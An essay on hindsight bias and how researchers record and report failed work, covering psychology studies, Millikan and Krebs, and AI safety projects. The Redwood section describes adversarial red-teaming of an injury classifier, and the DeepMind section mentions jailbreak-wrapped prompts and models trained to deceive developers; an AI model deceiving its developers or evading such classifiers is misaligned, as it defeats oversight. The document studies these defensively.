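*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

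In an earlier review, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham covered 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. For groups of equal size, that correlation equals a d of about 0.35, so the two reviews' results are closer than they look. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task.

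The effect was larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. An alignment project is much more like a case history, so the averages may overstate the problem. But researchers writing a retrospective often look back over many months, and in the Nixon study the bias for events that happened was more common after a longer gap. Nobody has tested this by having a few dozen research teams record forecasts in January and try to recall them in September. Until someone does, the student experiments are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

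Replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated it with 890 people and found an effect size (d) of 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated a 1977 study on the results of scientific experiments, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports a d of 0.40 from 608 people.

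Seda and colleagues, in their 2025 preprint *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. The interval is so lopsided that it may contain a misprint. FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its summary of the result matches the Brazilian preprint's almost word for word, so the two may describe a single sample. Most likely, the bias is real and its strength depends a lot on the people and materials. One failed replication is weak evidence against the bias, given a successful replication twice the size and dozens of earlier studies, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect is always ten points.

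Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, studied a situation closer to that of a researcher writing up a project. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their own results seemed afterwards. If committing to a plan in advance reduces hindsight bias, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected. The correlation between preregistering and finding the results expected was −0.01. Blank and colleagues said this surprised them at first, and suggested that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is.

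This result is awkward for anyone who recommends recording predictions as a cure for hindsight bias, but it doesn't show that the presenters remembered accurately, because the comparison doesn't include a record of what each of them expected beforehand. Researchers may also preregister the studies whose results they feel surest of, which would make those results seem more expected and could hide a benefit of preregistering. A preregistration usually states a hypothesis and an analysis plan, but it need not state how confident anyone was. The study didn't test whether rereading recorded probabilities helps.

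### Three parts, and what a log can correct

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three parts. In memory distortion, people misremember their earlier judgement. Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, that it would happen.

| Part | Typical thought | What a dated log can do |
|---|---|---|
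| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | Correct it directly, if the log contains the forecast |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | Show which other outcomes the author took seriously |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | Refute a claim to have known, but rarely settle what the author could have known |

Memory distortion is the simplest case because the log records what the person originally thought. It may also be hard to avoid without a log, since it seems to be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people estimated the values of some objects and later learned the values of other objects of the same kind. Their memories of their estimates moved towards the true values, which they hadn't been shown, and their estimates for new objects improved. If this carries over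 to research, six months of reading papers could change what someone remembers predicting, even before their own experiment has finished.

A log is less effective at correcting the belief that an outcome was inevitable. If Kwa had given himself a 60% chance of beating ACDC and then lost, the log would show only that he thought the outcome was uncertain. He could have been badly informed.

According to Roese and Vohs, a better story produces a stronger hindsight bias. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias if people find an explanation for it. One would expect this with Kwa's two-edge circuit, because his explanation made a suspected bug seem almost necessary.

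How foreseeable a failure seems depends on blame as well as memory. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel they had control over a failure tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they saw it coming all along. If so, the author of a failed project and its readers would err in opposite directions. A log entry that mentions the danger weeks earlier is evidence against the author's version, and one that gives good reasons for going ahead is evidence against the readers'. An entry can't show whether a more careful person would have noticed something that nobody wrote down.

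For people who don't have a log, the best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, physicians who gave a reason for each candidate diagnosis were less biased about the correct one afterwards, though some bias remained. Two or three alternatives seem about right. People who try to think of ten struggle, and may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was bound to happen.

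Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective, but in the review by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not get smaller effects. That result averages over many methods, so one of them could still work. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either. The 1991 review linked it to less bias, but the 2004 review, which had more studies of expertise and a tighter definition, found no relation. Senior researchers therefore have little reason to trust their memory of an old project just because they know the field well.

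### Millikan's missing drops

Historians can't assign outcomes to people at random, but they can compare what a scientist published with what he had written down in the laboratory. The best-known comparison concerns Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron at the University of Chicago. He watched tiny charged oil drops fall under gravity and rise in an electric field, and calculated each drop's charge q from its speeds. The charges came out as whole multiples of one unit,

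q = n × e

where e is the charge of a single electron. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, claimed to have found charges smaller than e, so it mattered a good deal whether Millikan had left any drops out.

In 1913 Millikan published results for 58 oil drops and wrote that this was "not a selected group of drops", but all those he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. For *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), the physicist and historian Gerald Holton went through Millikan's notebooks and counted about 140 drops. Millikan had written comments beside some of them on whether to publish, including "Error high will not use". Holton thought Millikan already believed in a single unit of charge and used that belief to decide which measurements to trust.

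Allan Franklin, in *Millikan's Published and Unpublished Data on Oil Drops* (1981), counted 175 drops and defended most of the selection. He set aside 68 from before 13 February 1912, the date of the first published drop, because he judged that Millikan was still getting the apparatus to work properly. Millikan published 58 of the remaining 107 and left out 49. Franklin recalculated the charge with excluded drops put back and found that it hardly changed, although leaving them out had made the result look more precise.

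David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, went further in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2001). He pointed out that the 1913 paper elsewhere describes the 58 as the drops with "complete series of observations". If the sentence about not selecting drops refers only to those drops, it is much less misleading than it looks when quoted alone.

All three were working from the same notebooks, and they could not have had this argument from the published paper alone. The notebooks show that Millikan recorded far more than 58 drops, but he often gave no reason for excluding one. He wrote "Error high will not use" long before the paper, but after he had seen that drop's result. To show that the result had not influenced his choice, he would have had to reject the drop before doing the calculation. He did abandon some drops without calculating a charge, and those exclusions are the easiest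 to defend.

Millikan also happened to be right that charge comes in whole units, which makes it hard to judge his choices fairly. Most readers would probably find the same comments damning in Ehrenhaft's notebooks. To judge whether Millikan's method was sound, readers have to imagine it being used by someone who turned out to be wrong.

### Krebs and the order of events

Frederic Holmes, a historian of science, used laboratory notebooks to reconstruct the sequence of a discovery. In 1931 and 1932, Hans Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit worked out that the liver makes urea through a cycle of reactions. The cycle uses ornithine and then regenerates it, so a small amount can help produce a lot of urea. For *Hans Krebs* (two volumes, 1991 and 1993), Holmes traced the experiments day by day and spent many hours going over the notebooks with Krebs, more than 40 years after the work.

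In November 1931, Krebs and Henseleit found that ornithine speeds up urea production, but they didn't arrive at the urea cycle until the following year. The experiment seems decisive to someone who knows about the cycle, but for several months they didn't know what the result meant. A textbook can cover those months in a single sentence, which makes the cycle seem to follow directly from the experiment.

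Krebs's notebooks are good evidence of what he tried and when, but they contain less about his reasons. Holmes therefore needed Krebs to explain much of the context, which meant relying on the sort of memory that the psychologists distrust. Holmes could check some of these memories against the notebooks. If Krebs recalled doing one experiment because of another, the notebooks could show whether he did them in that order. The dated folders of code that Tan recommends would allow the same check.

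The biologist Peter Medawar blamed the form of the scientific paper itself. In *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, a 1963 radio talk, he argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that scientists invent data. He said the usual order, with results before discussion, suggests that the researcher collected facts without expecting anything and then saw what they meant. Medawar believed that scientists start from a guess, which determines what they observe, and he wanted them to put the discussion first.

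Medawar argued from his own experience and his view of scientific method, and he didn't compare papers with notebooks. Krebs's case partly supports him, because the papers don't show the months of puzzlement. But Medawar's remedy of moving the discussion to the front wouldn't restore them. The author would still write the discussion after the work was done, and would probably open it with the guess that worked.

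Holmes offered a partial answer to Medawar in *Scientific Writing and Scientific Discovery* (1987). He studied successive drafts by the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier and found that Lavoisier was still developing his ideas as he wrote and revised. If writing is part of the discovery, then the paper isn't simply a false report of thinking already finished in the laboratory. This is a good defence of papers as science, but it doesn't make them better records of what the author expected at the start. Lavoisier's drafts are more useful for that than the version he printed.

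### What scientists forget from their own meetings

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided the gaps in notebooks by following four molecular biology laboratories in the early 1990s and recording their meetings, where researchers presented unfinished work and argued about odd results. In *How Scientists Think* (1997) he reported that they often reasoned by analogy, usually with a closely related organism or gene. When he asked them later, they remembered the conclusions but little about the analogies they had used.

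Dunbar recorded working scientists discussing their own projects, so his evidence doesn't depend on students answering questions about Nepal. But four laboratories are a small sample, and tapes of meetings don't capture what people thought outside them. He also observed ordinary forgetting rather than hindsight bias. A biologist who forgets an analogy hasn't misremembered a forecast as closer to the truth than it was, and may have no false belief about the analogy.

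Nanda's uncertainty about how he thought of flipping the Othello board seems to be an example of this. A researcher probably wouldn't think to record a comparison that took ten seconds to make and was no longer needed by the end of the conversation.

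## Reports of failed and abandoned projects

Few people write about projects that went nowhere. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), written by the blogger BorisTheBrave in June 2025, reports on three that didn't work out. He had spent the first half of the year on sabbatical, teaching himself AI safety through small research projects.

### Three projects from a sabbatical

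In one project, Boris asked how language models multiply. Subhash Kantamneni had found that models store the numbers from 1 to 360 in a helix. One direction in the activations grows steadily with the number, while several pairs of directions encode it as an angle, like clock hands turning at different speeds. A model can use these angles to add. Because

log(a × b) = log a + log b

it could in principle multiply in the same way if it stored logarithms. Boris adapted the code and did find a direction that tracked the logarithm. But ablating it (removing it from the activations) had no significant effect, and there was no sign of the angles. He concluded that models probably don't multiply the way they add.

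Between 1 and 360, a number and its logarithm have a correlation of about 0.88, so a direction that tracks one will also track the other fairly well. Without the ablation, readers could easily have taken the direction as good evidence of a multiplication circuit.

Boris also trained small networks to memorise random true-or-false facts, although Nanda had told him that the problem of how models memorise was "cursed". His networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. A table of 100 × 100 random facts contains 10,000 bits, so at that rate a network needs about 5,000 parameters, not counting its input and output layers. He later learned that this rate was a standard result in machine learning. He concluded that the problem was hard partly because the circuits depended on coincidences in the random facts. If so, the circuits probably have no meaning for researchers to interpret.

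The last project used ITDA, a kind of sparse autoencoder that is far easier to train than the usual ones. Its inventor, Patrick Leask, had given Boris an early copy of the paper. Boris extended the method and improved its reconstruction error by 10%, but he couldn't convince himself that the features were good enough to justify more time, and he had other things to do. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on ordinary sparse autoencoders the same year.)

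Strictly speaking, only the multiplication project ended in a negative result. In the memorisation project, Boris got a correct answer that other people already had. He dropped ITDA based on a judgement of quality that readers can't check from his summary.

### The projects that died earlier

One reader strongly upvoted the post but thought the title was slightly misleading, since all three projects had code and a write-up, which is further than most failed projects get. The reader wanted to hear about projects that had failed earlier, and about embarrassing mistakes such as an obvious blunder or a bad decision. The closest example of such a mistake in the post was rediscovering the 2-bit result. The reader argued that newcomers tend to repeat the same early mistakes, and that experienced researchers no longer notice some of them.

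Boris replied that he had started the projects just to learn and hadn't focused on producing anything serious. He also said that scheduling conflicts had made it hard to find collaborators, and that he hadn't expected anyone to read the projects in such depth. He didn't add any earlier failures. He had said at the start that he was writing up the projects that "still have something to say", even if the results were mostly negative. The record was fairly complete, but the reader later noticed that the code for the ITDA project was in a private repository.

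The rule is a reasonable way to avoid boring readers, but it makes the post a poor guide to how often projects fail. Boris names three other projects from the same period that produced something useful, so a reader who counted only the projects he describes would find three successes and three failures.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading such a count can be. Suppose a researcher starts 20 projects. Five succeed, five fail and get a write-up, and ten die without any record. A reader sees ten projects, half of them successful, when the true success rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. In general,

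apparent success rate = S ÷ (S + r × F)

where S is the number of successes, F the number of failures, and r the share of failures that the researcher publishes. Here r is one third. If r were zero, the apparent rate would be 100%, so publishing some failures helps a great deal, but readers can't correct for the rest unless they know how many projects there were.

Missing write-ups also distort the apparent causes of failure. Suppose that a beginner's mistake ended eight of the ten unrecorded projects but only one of the five with a write-up (these numbers are also invented). Readers would think such mistakes caused 20% of failures, when the true figure would be 60% (nine of 15). This is the stronger reason to want write-ups of embarrassing failures, because a project that fails in its first week probably fails for a reason that a beginner could avoid.

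### Redwood's injury classifier

Unlike Boris, Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021 to work on AI safety, had earlier claims to withdraw. Its first major project used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail and developers then train the model on them. Redwood hoped that a similar procedure could one day stop a powerful AI system from ever doing something catastrophic.

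Redwood chose injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described somebody getting hurt, and the system discarded the sentence unless that probability was very low. The team set the threshold so strictly that the system discarded over half of the generated sentences. This hardly affected writing quality, since human raters preferred the unfiltered sentence only about 51% of the time.

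Buck Shlegeris described the project publicly in September 2021, about seven weeks after it began. He wanted a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury it missed. He wasn't sure how reliable it should be, but suggested a level that would require the team to do something novel. He also listed some of the classifier's worst mistakes so far, including one on a story in which the narrator drops a baby while running.

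In May 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, presented the finished work, including a tool that helped people find the classifier's mistakes. Redwood's summary for the alignment forums described it as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of an AI system deceiving its developers. Four months later, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team had fallen well short of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression. (The author is Daniel Ziegler, the first author of the paper.)

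| Question | Redwood's answer in May 2022 | Redwood's answer in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an injury get through at random? | 2.5% with no filter, 0.003% with the basic classifier, 0.002% after adversarial training | Adversarial training didn't reduce the rate |
| How hard is it to find a mistake on purpose? | With the tools, 26 minutes on average, up from 13 | One glaring mistake took about 40 minutes |
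| How much do the tools help an attacker? | About 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling | About twice as fast as working without them |
| Should the project have produced a safe writer rather than a filter? | No, a filter would do | Yes, it would have been a better test |

Few of the original numbers were wrong. The main problem was that they were easy to misinterpret. The fall from 2.5% to 0.003% came from an ordinary classifier with a strict threshold, before any adversarial training. The further fall to 0.002% was a difference of one sentence in 100,000, and Redwood had said in May that the error bars were large and that adversarial training hadn't helped on random examples.

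Readers found some of the weaknesses first. Under the May summary, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whether the project had worked, since a person looking for mistakes needed only twice as long as before. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. A team member replied that there had been real progress on defence but that he had also hoped for more. Another reader objected that the "1,000 times" figure compared people using the tools to find mistakes with people labelling random sentences, and said the fair comparison was with people looking for mistakes without the tools. Redwood then ran that comparison and got a factor of two. One of the team had earlier guessed a factor of about ten for the main tool.

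After the paper, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the tools to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier made a glaring mistake, giving the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

Redwood left the May summary online and added a note at the top saying that its tone had been too positive, so readers can compare both versions and see how the team's opinion changed. Kwa, by contrast, changed at least one detail in his journal without marking it.

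### Which lessons had evidence behind them

dmz drew three main lessons about how to achieve robustness and labelled them "informed speculation". The contractors should have looked for the most blatant injuries, the team should have retrained the classifier much more often, and the task should have been one where a model has to be competent to cause a catastrophe.

The facts behind the first two are well documented. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character only implies that somebody's throat was slit the day before. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of its tools. In May, by contrast, Redwood had defined adversarial training as repeatedly adding "egregious failures" to the training data.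 A reader with only the May summary would have assumed that Redwood had done roughly this.

But nobody had shown that these choices caused the failure, and dmz didn't claim otherwise. To find out, Redwood would have had to repeat the project with different instructions and more frequent training. dmz listed both ideas among the questions the team would study next on simpler tasks. Another possible cause comes from a follow-up result, which showed that the classifier hadn't even learned the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples it was trained on, perhaps because the models were too small.

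A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a bigger model would fix that without teaching anyone much about alignment. Shlegeris had recognized this competence problem in September 2021. He didn't count a missed injury as a failure if the writing model also didn't understand that somebody had been hurt, but he said he wasn't sure how to define this or whether it was the right decision. So the team didn't invent the concern afterwards to explain a bad result, though hindsight may have made it seem more important than it was.

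The older record also shows a change of mind that is missing from the 2022 correction, so someone who read only the correction would think the idea of a single model that writes safely without a filter was new. Shlegeris had planned to train such a model, but by May 2022 Redwood had decided that this would mainly save computing time. In September, dmz thought that it would have made a better final product, because it would describe an injury only if it knew how.

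dmz also denied that the project had produced a clean negative result, since mistakes in the training process could explain the outcome. That sounds like an excuse, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose, to invent a number, that a team working this clumsily would fail 80% of the time even if adversarial training could do the job. By Bayes' rule, one failure then raises the odds that the method can't work by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The same argument would protect almost any method from almost any failure, though, so it is worth much more if the team names its mistakes and somebody tries again without them.

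The team did try simpler tasks. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, wrote in a 2023 comment under someone else's criticism of the organization that the team had stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted. He said one or two months should have been enough to make that decision. He blamed some of the delay on not knowing the literature, since the team had spent a few weeks stuck on a problem equivalent to a known one.

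### Was it "wholly unsurprising"?

In spring 2023, a group of anonymous contributors quoted dmz's admission and called the failure "wholly unsurprising", given almost a decade of similar failures by hundreds or even thousands of researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who works on the robustness of machine-learning systems, quoted the phrase in a comment but disagreed with the comparison it relied on.

The critics cited RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand deliberate attacks. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, usually too little for a person to notice. The critics said that the best accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was still below 50%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the best method in late 2020 classified 65.87% of images correctly under attack. The best-known method from 2018 reached 44.04%, and a classifier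 with ordinary training got none right.

Given these numbers, a small team was unlikely to reach near-perfect reliability at its first attempt, especially since Redwood's attackers could write whatever they liked. But an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas Redwood's classifier could reject half of all harmless sentences. This made its job easier, and the ranking doesn't show by how much.

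Hendrycks thought the better comparison was with language models trained on examples that people had written to fool them. Meta and others had done this before Redwood, and he guessed there were perhaps 100 such papers. A Redwood researcher agreed and said he had broken one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the team's tools to break Redwood's. This is one person's experience with two models built for different tasks, but it suggests that Redwood's classifier was fairly robust compared with the closest earlier work, even though it fell far short of its target.

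Neither Hendrycks nor the critics pointed to a forecast they had made before the result. The critics' anonymity makes it even harder to check what they had expected. They wrote six months after reading that the project had failed, so they already knew the outcome, like Fischhoff's students who knew who had won the war in Nepal. Redwood's 2021 description set a goal but gave no probability of reaching it.

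The best evidence that the failure was foreseeable comes from Steinhardt, who was defending the choice of project. He said a random machine-learning researcher would have called the problem infeasible if asked. He didn't consider that a reason to avoid it, because people had also advised him against many of his most successful projects. He argued that after any ambitious project fails, somebody can tell a convincing story about why the failure was obvious. The critics replied that they objected only to the lack of a new approach, not to the problem itself, and edited their post to say so.

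It is probably fair to call the failure to reach the full target "unsurprising", but "wholly" is too strong. If Redwood had thought it had a 10% chance, it would have expected to fail, and the project could still have been worth trying. The critics' narrower complaint, that more reading would have saved time, has better support because Steinhardt, who was involved in the project, partly confirmed it.

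### A start-up that closed

In 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a company meant to automate safety research, published a much longer post-mortem. A researcher would describe an experiment, such as replicating a published result with one change, and the system would write the code, run it and return a report. The founder had begun in late 2024 and gone through two co-founders. The company raised $125,000.

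In early 2026 he made a last attempt to prove that the system worked, using RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. Over a month, and with about $30,000 of compute, the average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale where 1 matches METR's reference solution. These averages leave out outliers, and he doesn't give his rule for excluding them. Meanwhile, a friend who tried the public app couldn't work out how to use it. The founder was burned out and decided to stop unless somebody funded him. In April a large funder, Coefficient Giving, turned down his $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

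His explanations for the failure include:

- AI companies were building similar tools faster than an outsider could
- he spent too much time raising money and still had too little of it
- he was doing three people's jobs
- he hardly showed anyone his work
- he ignored his doubts about both co-founders

The post-mortem includes a chronology, which helps readers check some of these explanations. The dates support the first one, since he spent money on his own coding agent before Anthropic released Claude Code, which made his agent redundant. The failed demonstration supports the point about not showing people his work, since he could have held one a year earlier.

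Other explanations are much harder to check. The founder thinks he should have produced the RE-Bench results six to ten months earlier, because funders respond to that kind of output. Yet when he shared the results with METR he got no clear follow-up, and they didn't save the company. They might have been more impressive earlier, when competing systems were weaker, but he never tried this, so it is a guess. He also regrets not giving funders numerical estimates of how much his work would reduce the risk from AI. He had considered such estimates meaningless, and a commenter urged him not to conclude that he should have included them, arguing that distrust of invented numbers is a good reason to leave them out.

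The chronology appears to have been written in retrospect. It doesn't quote notes from the time that give a reason for a decision before its outcome was known, so he identified even the better-supported causes afterwards. With one company and at least five plausible causes, nobody could say which was decisive. He deliberately leaves out why he split with his co-founders, saying only that readers can assume the standard reasons, and he showed both of them the post before publishing it. That was considerate, and he is open about the omission, but the omission may hide one of the main causes.

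### What people risk by admitting failure

Redwood's correction was popular. It had reached 143 karma, compared with 142 for the May summary it corrected. In a later review, Habryka praised the team for being willing to say "oops" and move on. Boris got several paragraphs of advice and an offer to introduce him to people and programmes that might support his research. By the time he replied, he had joined MATS, the training programme Kwa had applied to.

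Redwood's critics also quoted dmz's candid remarks in a post arguing that the organisation had produced too little for the money it received, about $21 million including the cost of running a shared office. They complained that much of Redwood's research was unpublished, but they could say little in detail about that work. Other organisations might conclude from this exchange that it is safer to publish nothing about their failures.

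Redwood could probably bear the risk of admitting failure publicly better than most. Its main funder had a senior member on its board and staff working in its office, and according to the critics it already knew Redwood's plans and current thinking, so it would have learned very little from a public admission. The project had also succeeded by conventional standards, since Ziegler and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS. Boris was on sabbatical, and Coordinal's founder published only after he had stopped and the funder had turned him down. People with pending grant applications have more to lose and are probably underrepresented in public failure reports.

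The founder still needed work, which may have affected what he wrote. He ends with a long list of what he had built and learned, parts of which read like a CV. He also reports that he applied to METR and didn't get past the work trial. Readers can trust this admission more than the list, because it doesn't help him find work.

Writing up a project also takes time, which the critics estimated at perhaps 10–20% of the time spent on the project itself. That is reasonable for a result that other people will use, but a researcher who abandons a project in its second week would have to spend a day describing something embarrassing that may interest nobody.

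A funder who wants honest records can easily penalize applicants who provide them by accident. If two applicants have each had two successes and eight failures, and one lists all ten projects while the other lists only the successes, the second looks better unless the funder asks how many projects each one started. Asking everyone for a complete list, with one line on each project, would remove most of that advantage. A researcher can also promise at the start to share the results however they turn out. Turner made that promise only after he had his results.

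## Progress notes from research teams and laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published some of their unfinished alignment work. Their researchers work for companies with secrets to protect and often publish as a team, whereas Boris needed nobody's permission to write up three failed projects.

OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, invites readers to think of the blog as "a lab notebook". The blog is for ideas that are too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a paper, including some that OpenAI would otherwise not have published. The company sets no schedule and doesn't explain who approves posts. It warns that posts won't be full papers but promises "rigorous research contributions". That standard would exclude much of what makes a notebook useful, and it's hard to imagine a company publishing Kwa's entry about the corner of the Go board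 as a rigorous research contribution.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts progress updates on the Alignment Forum. It took the idea from the Circuits Updates that Anthropic's interpretability team was then publishing monthly. Nanda (2024) introduced the first update, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, in April 2024 as a series of snippets that might interest other researchers but didn't meet the team's bar for a paper. The team expected to be wrong about some of them and asked readers to treat them like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The update on sparse autoencoders followed 11 months later, so DeepMind's series has been much less regular than Anthropic's. The forum page that collects the series, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, also lists a job advertisement. OpenAI ended its opening post with one too, so recruitment is probably part of the purpose.

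These notes let one team check another's ideas quickly. Some features in a sparse autoencoder "die" during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. In January 2024 Anthropic's team suggested reviving them with an extra training term called ghost grads. By April Nanda and his colleagues had tried it and found it did worse than resampling, the method they already used. Multiplying the term by the share of dead features made it competitive, but they saw no compelling reason to switch. They also reported difficulties training sparse autoencoders on compressed versions of tracr networks, the kind Kwa had used to test his circuit-finding method. Both findings are too small for a paper but could save another researcher a few weeks.

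The DeepMind snippets are written as short, finished reports. The longer ones run from motivation through method and results to conclusions, and the team published them after it knew how the experiments had turned out. The sparse autoencoder update, though, looks lightly edited. It still has two "TODO" placeholders where cross-references should be, and a reader had to correct a label. This suggests that nobody copy-edited it as a journal would, but it doesn't show whether the company checked it for secrets.

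### A method loses its priority

By March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, like much of the field, had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a language model's "true" features, so it was hard to tell how well the method worked. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something. The team wanted a task that other people cared about and that it could score objectively.

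The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in user prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking how many words a harmful request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

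The team compared a sparse probe, which could use only a few of the autoencoder's features, with a baseline linear probe on the full activations. They hoped the restriction would make the sparse probe work better on new prompts. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts that won't hold for other prompts. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, and each concept has its own feature, then training a sparse probe should select the right features.

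Smith and colleagues scored the linear probe by its AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

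Another test helps explain why. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, or 0.039 on new ones with the version trained further on chat. If those figures are in AUROC, as they appear to be, the chance of ranking a new pair of prompts wrongly rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. The autoencoder had discarded information that made little difference on familiar prompts but mattered more on new ones.

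The comparison was a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, as the team points out. While inspecting an early version of the data, the team found that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. A reader raised the deeper objection that the labels came from people, and that the model might have its own, slightly different concept of harmful intent, which the autoencoder had found correctly. The reader suggested testing whether the features could predict the model's behaviour, such as refusals. That would better test whether sparse autoencoders reveal how a model thinks, but it wouldn't change the advice for somebody who needs a harmful-prompt detector today.

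### What the team had expected

Smith and colleagues admit they were wrong. They hadn't expected sparse probes to win on familiar prompts but thought they might win on new ones, and they call what happened "the opposite of what we predicted". People rarely invent a failed prediction, so this is fairly credible. But they give no probability and quote no earlier note, so readers can't tell whether they had been 55% or 90% sure. They had much more to learn from the result if they had been 90% sure.

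They also say that, in hindsight, they are much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new prompts. They may have thought harder about it, or the result may have made their old argument look weaker than it was, an effect like the one Fischhoff found in his students. A page of reasoning written before the experiment would help readers distinguish these explanations.

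In the comments, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, did more to document his past beliefs. He said he had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. As evidence, he quoted an early description of one of his projects, a private message to Nanda, and something he had written in April 2024. Readers can't check the private message, but Nanda could have objected if Marks had misquoted it.

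The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, at least for now. It said the probing results alone wouldn't have persuaded it, but the accumulation of similar results from other projects on probing, unlearning and steering did. This makes sense if the results are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four negative results is 1.5 times as likely if sparse autoencoders have little practical value as it would be otherwise. Together they would multiply the odds of that conclusion by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

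*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the parallel study of probing, wasn't fully independent of the DeepMind update, since two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked on both. The update also mentions a contrary finding by Anthropic researchers, who saw a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

The parallel study has since appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets, the one job where Smith's team had found them clearly helpful. Kantamneni's team didn't rule out other uses, and in a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they thought it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of the method, as long as nobody took this to mean the current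 version was great. The DeepMind team planned to move on to comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. One member compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, which can give researchers a first impression of data but usually does worse than a supervised method once they know what they're looking for.

### A logbook from a training run

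Engineers at Meta have published a much fuller record than any of these notes. In 2022 the company released OPT-175B, a language model meant to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the logbook of its training run. In Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company said it was releasing all its notes on the development process so that other researchers could build on the work and see how much computing and human effort it had taken. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, and documents the work of the on-call engineers who kept the run going.

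In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that hardware failures over two months forced at least 35 manual restarts of the training run, and they estimate more than 70 automatic ones. The team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the model's error began to climb, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) and carried on. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

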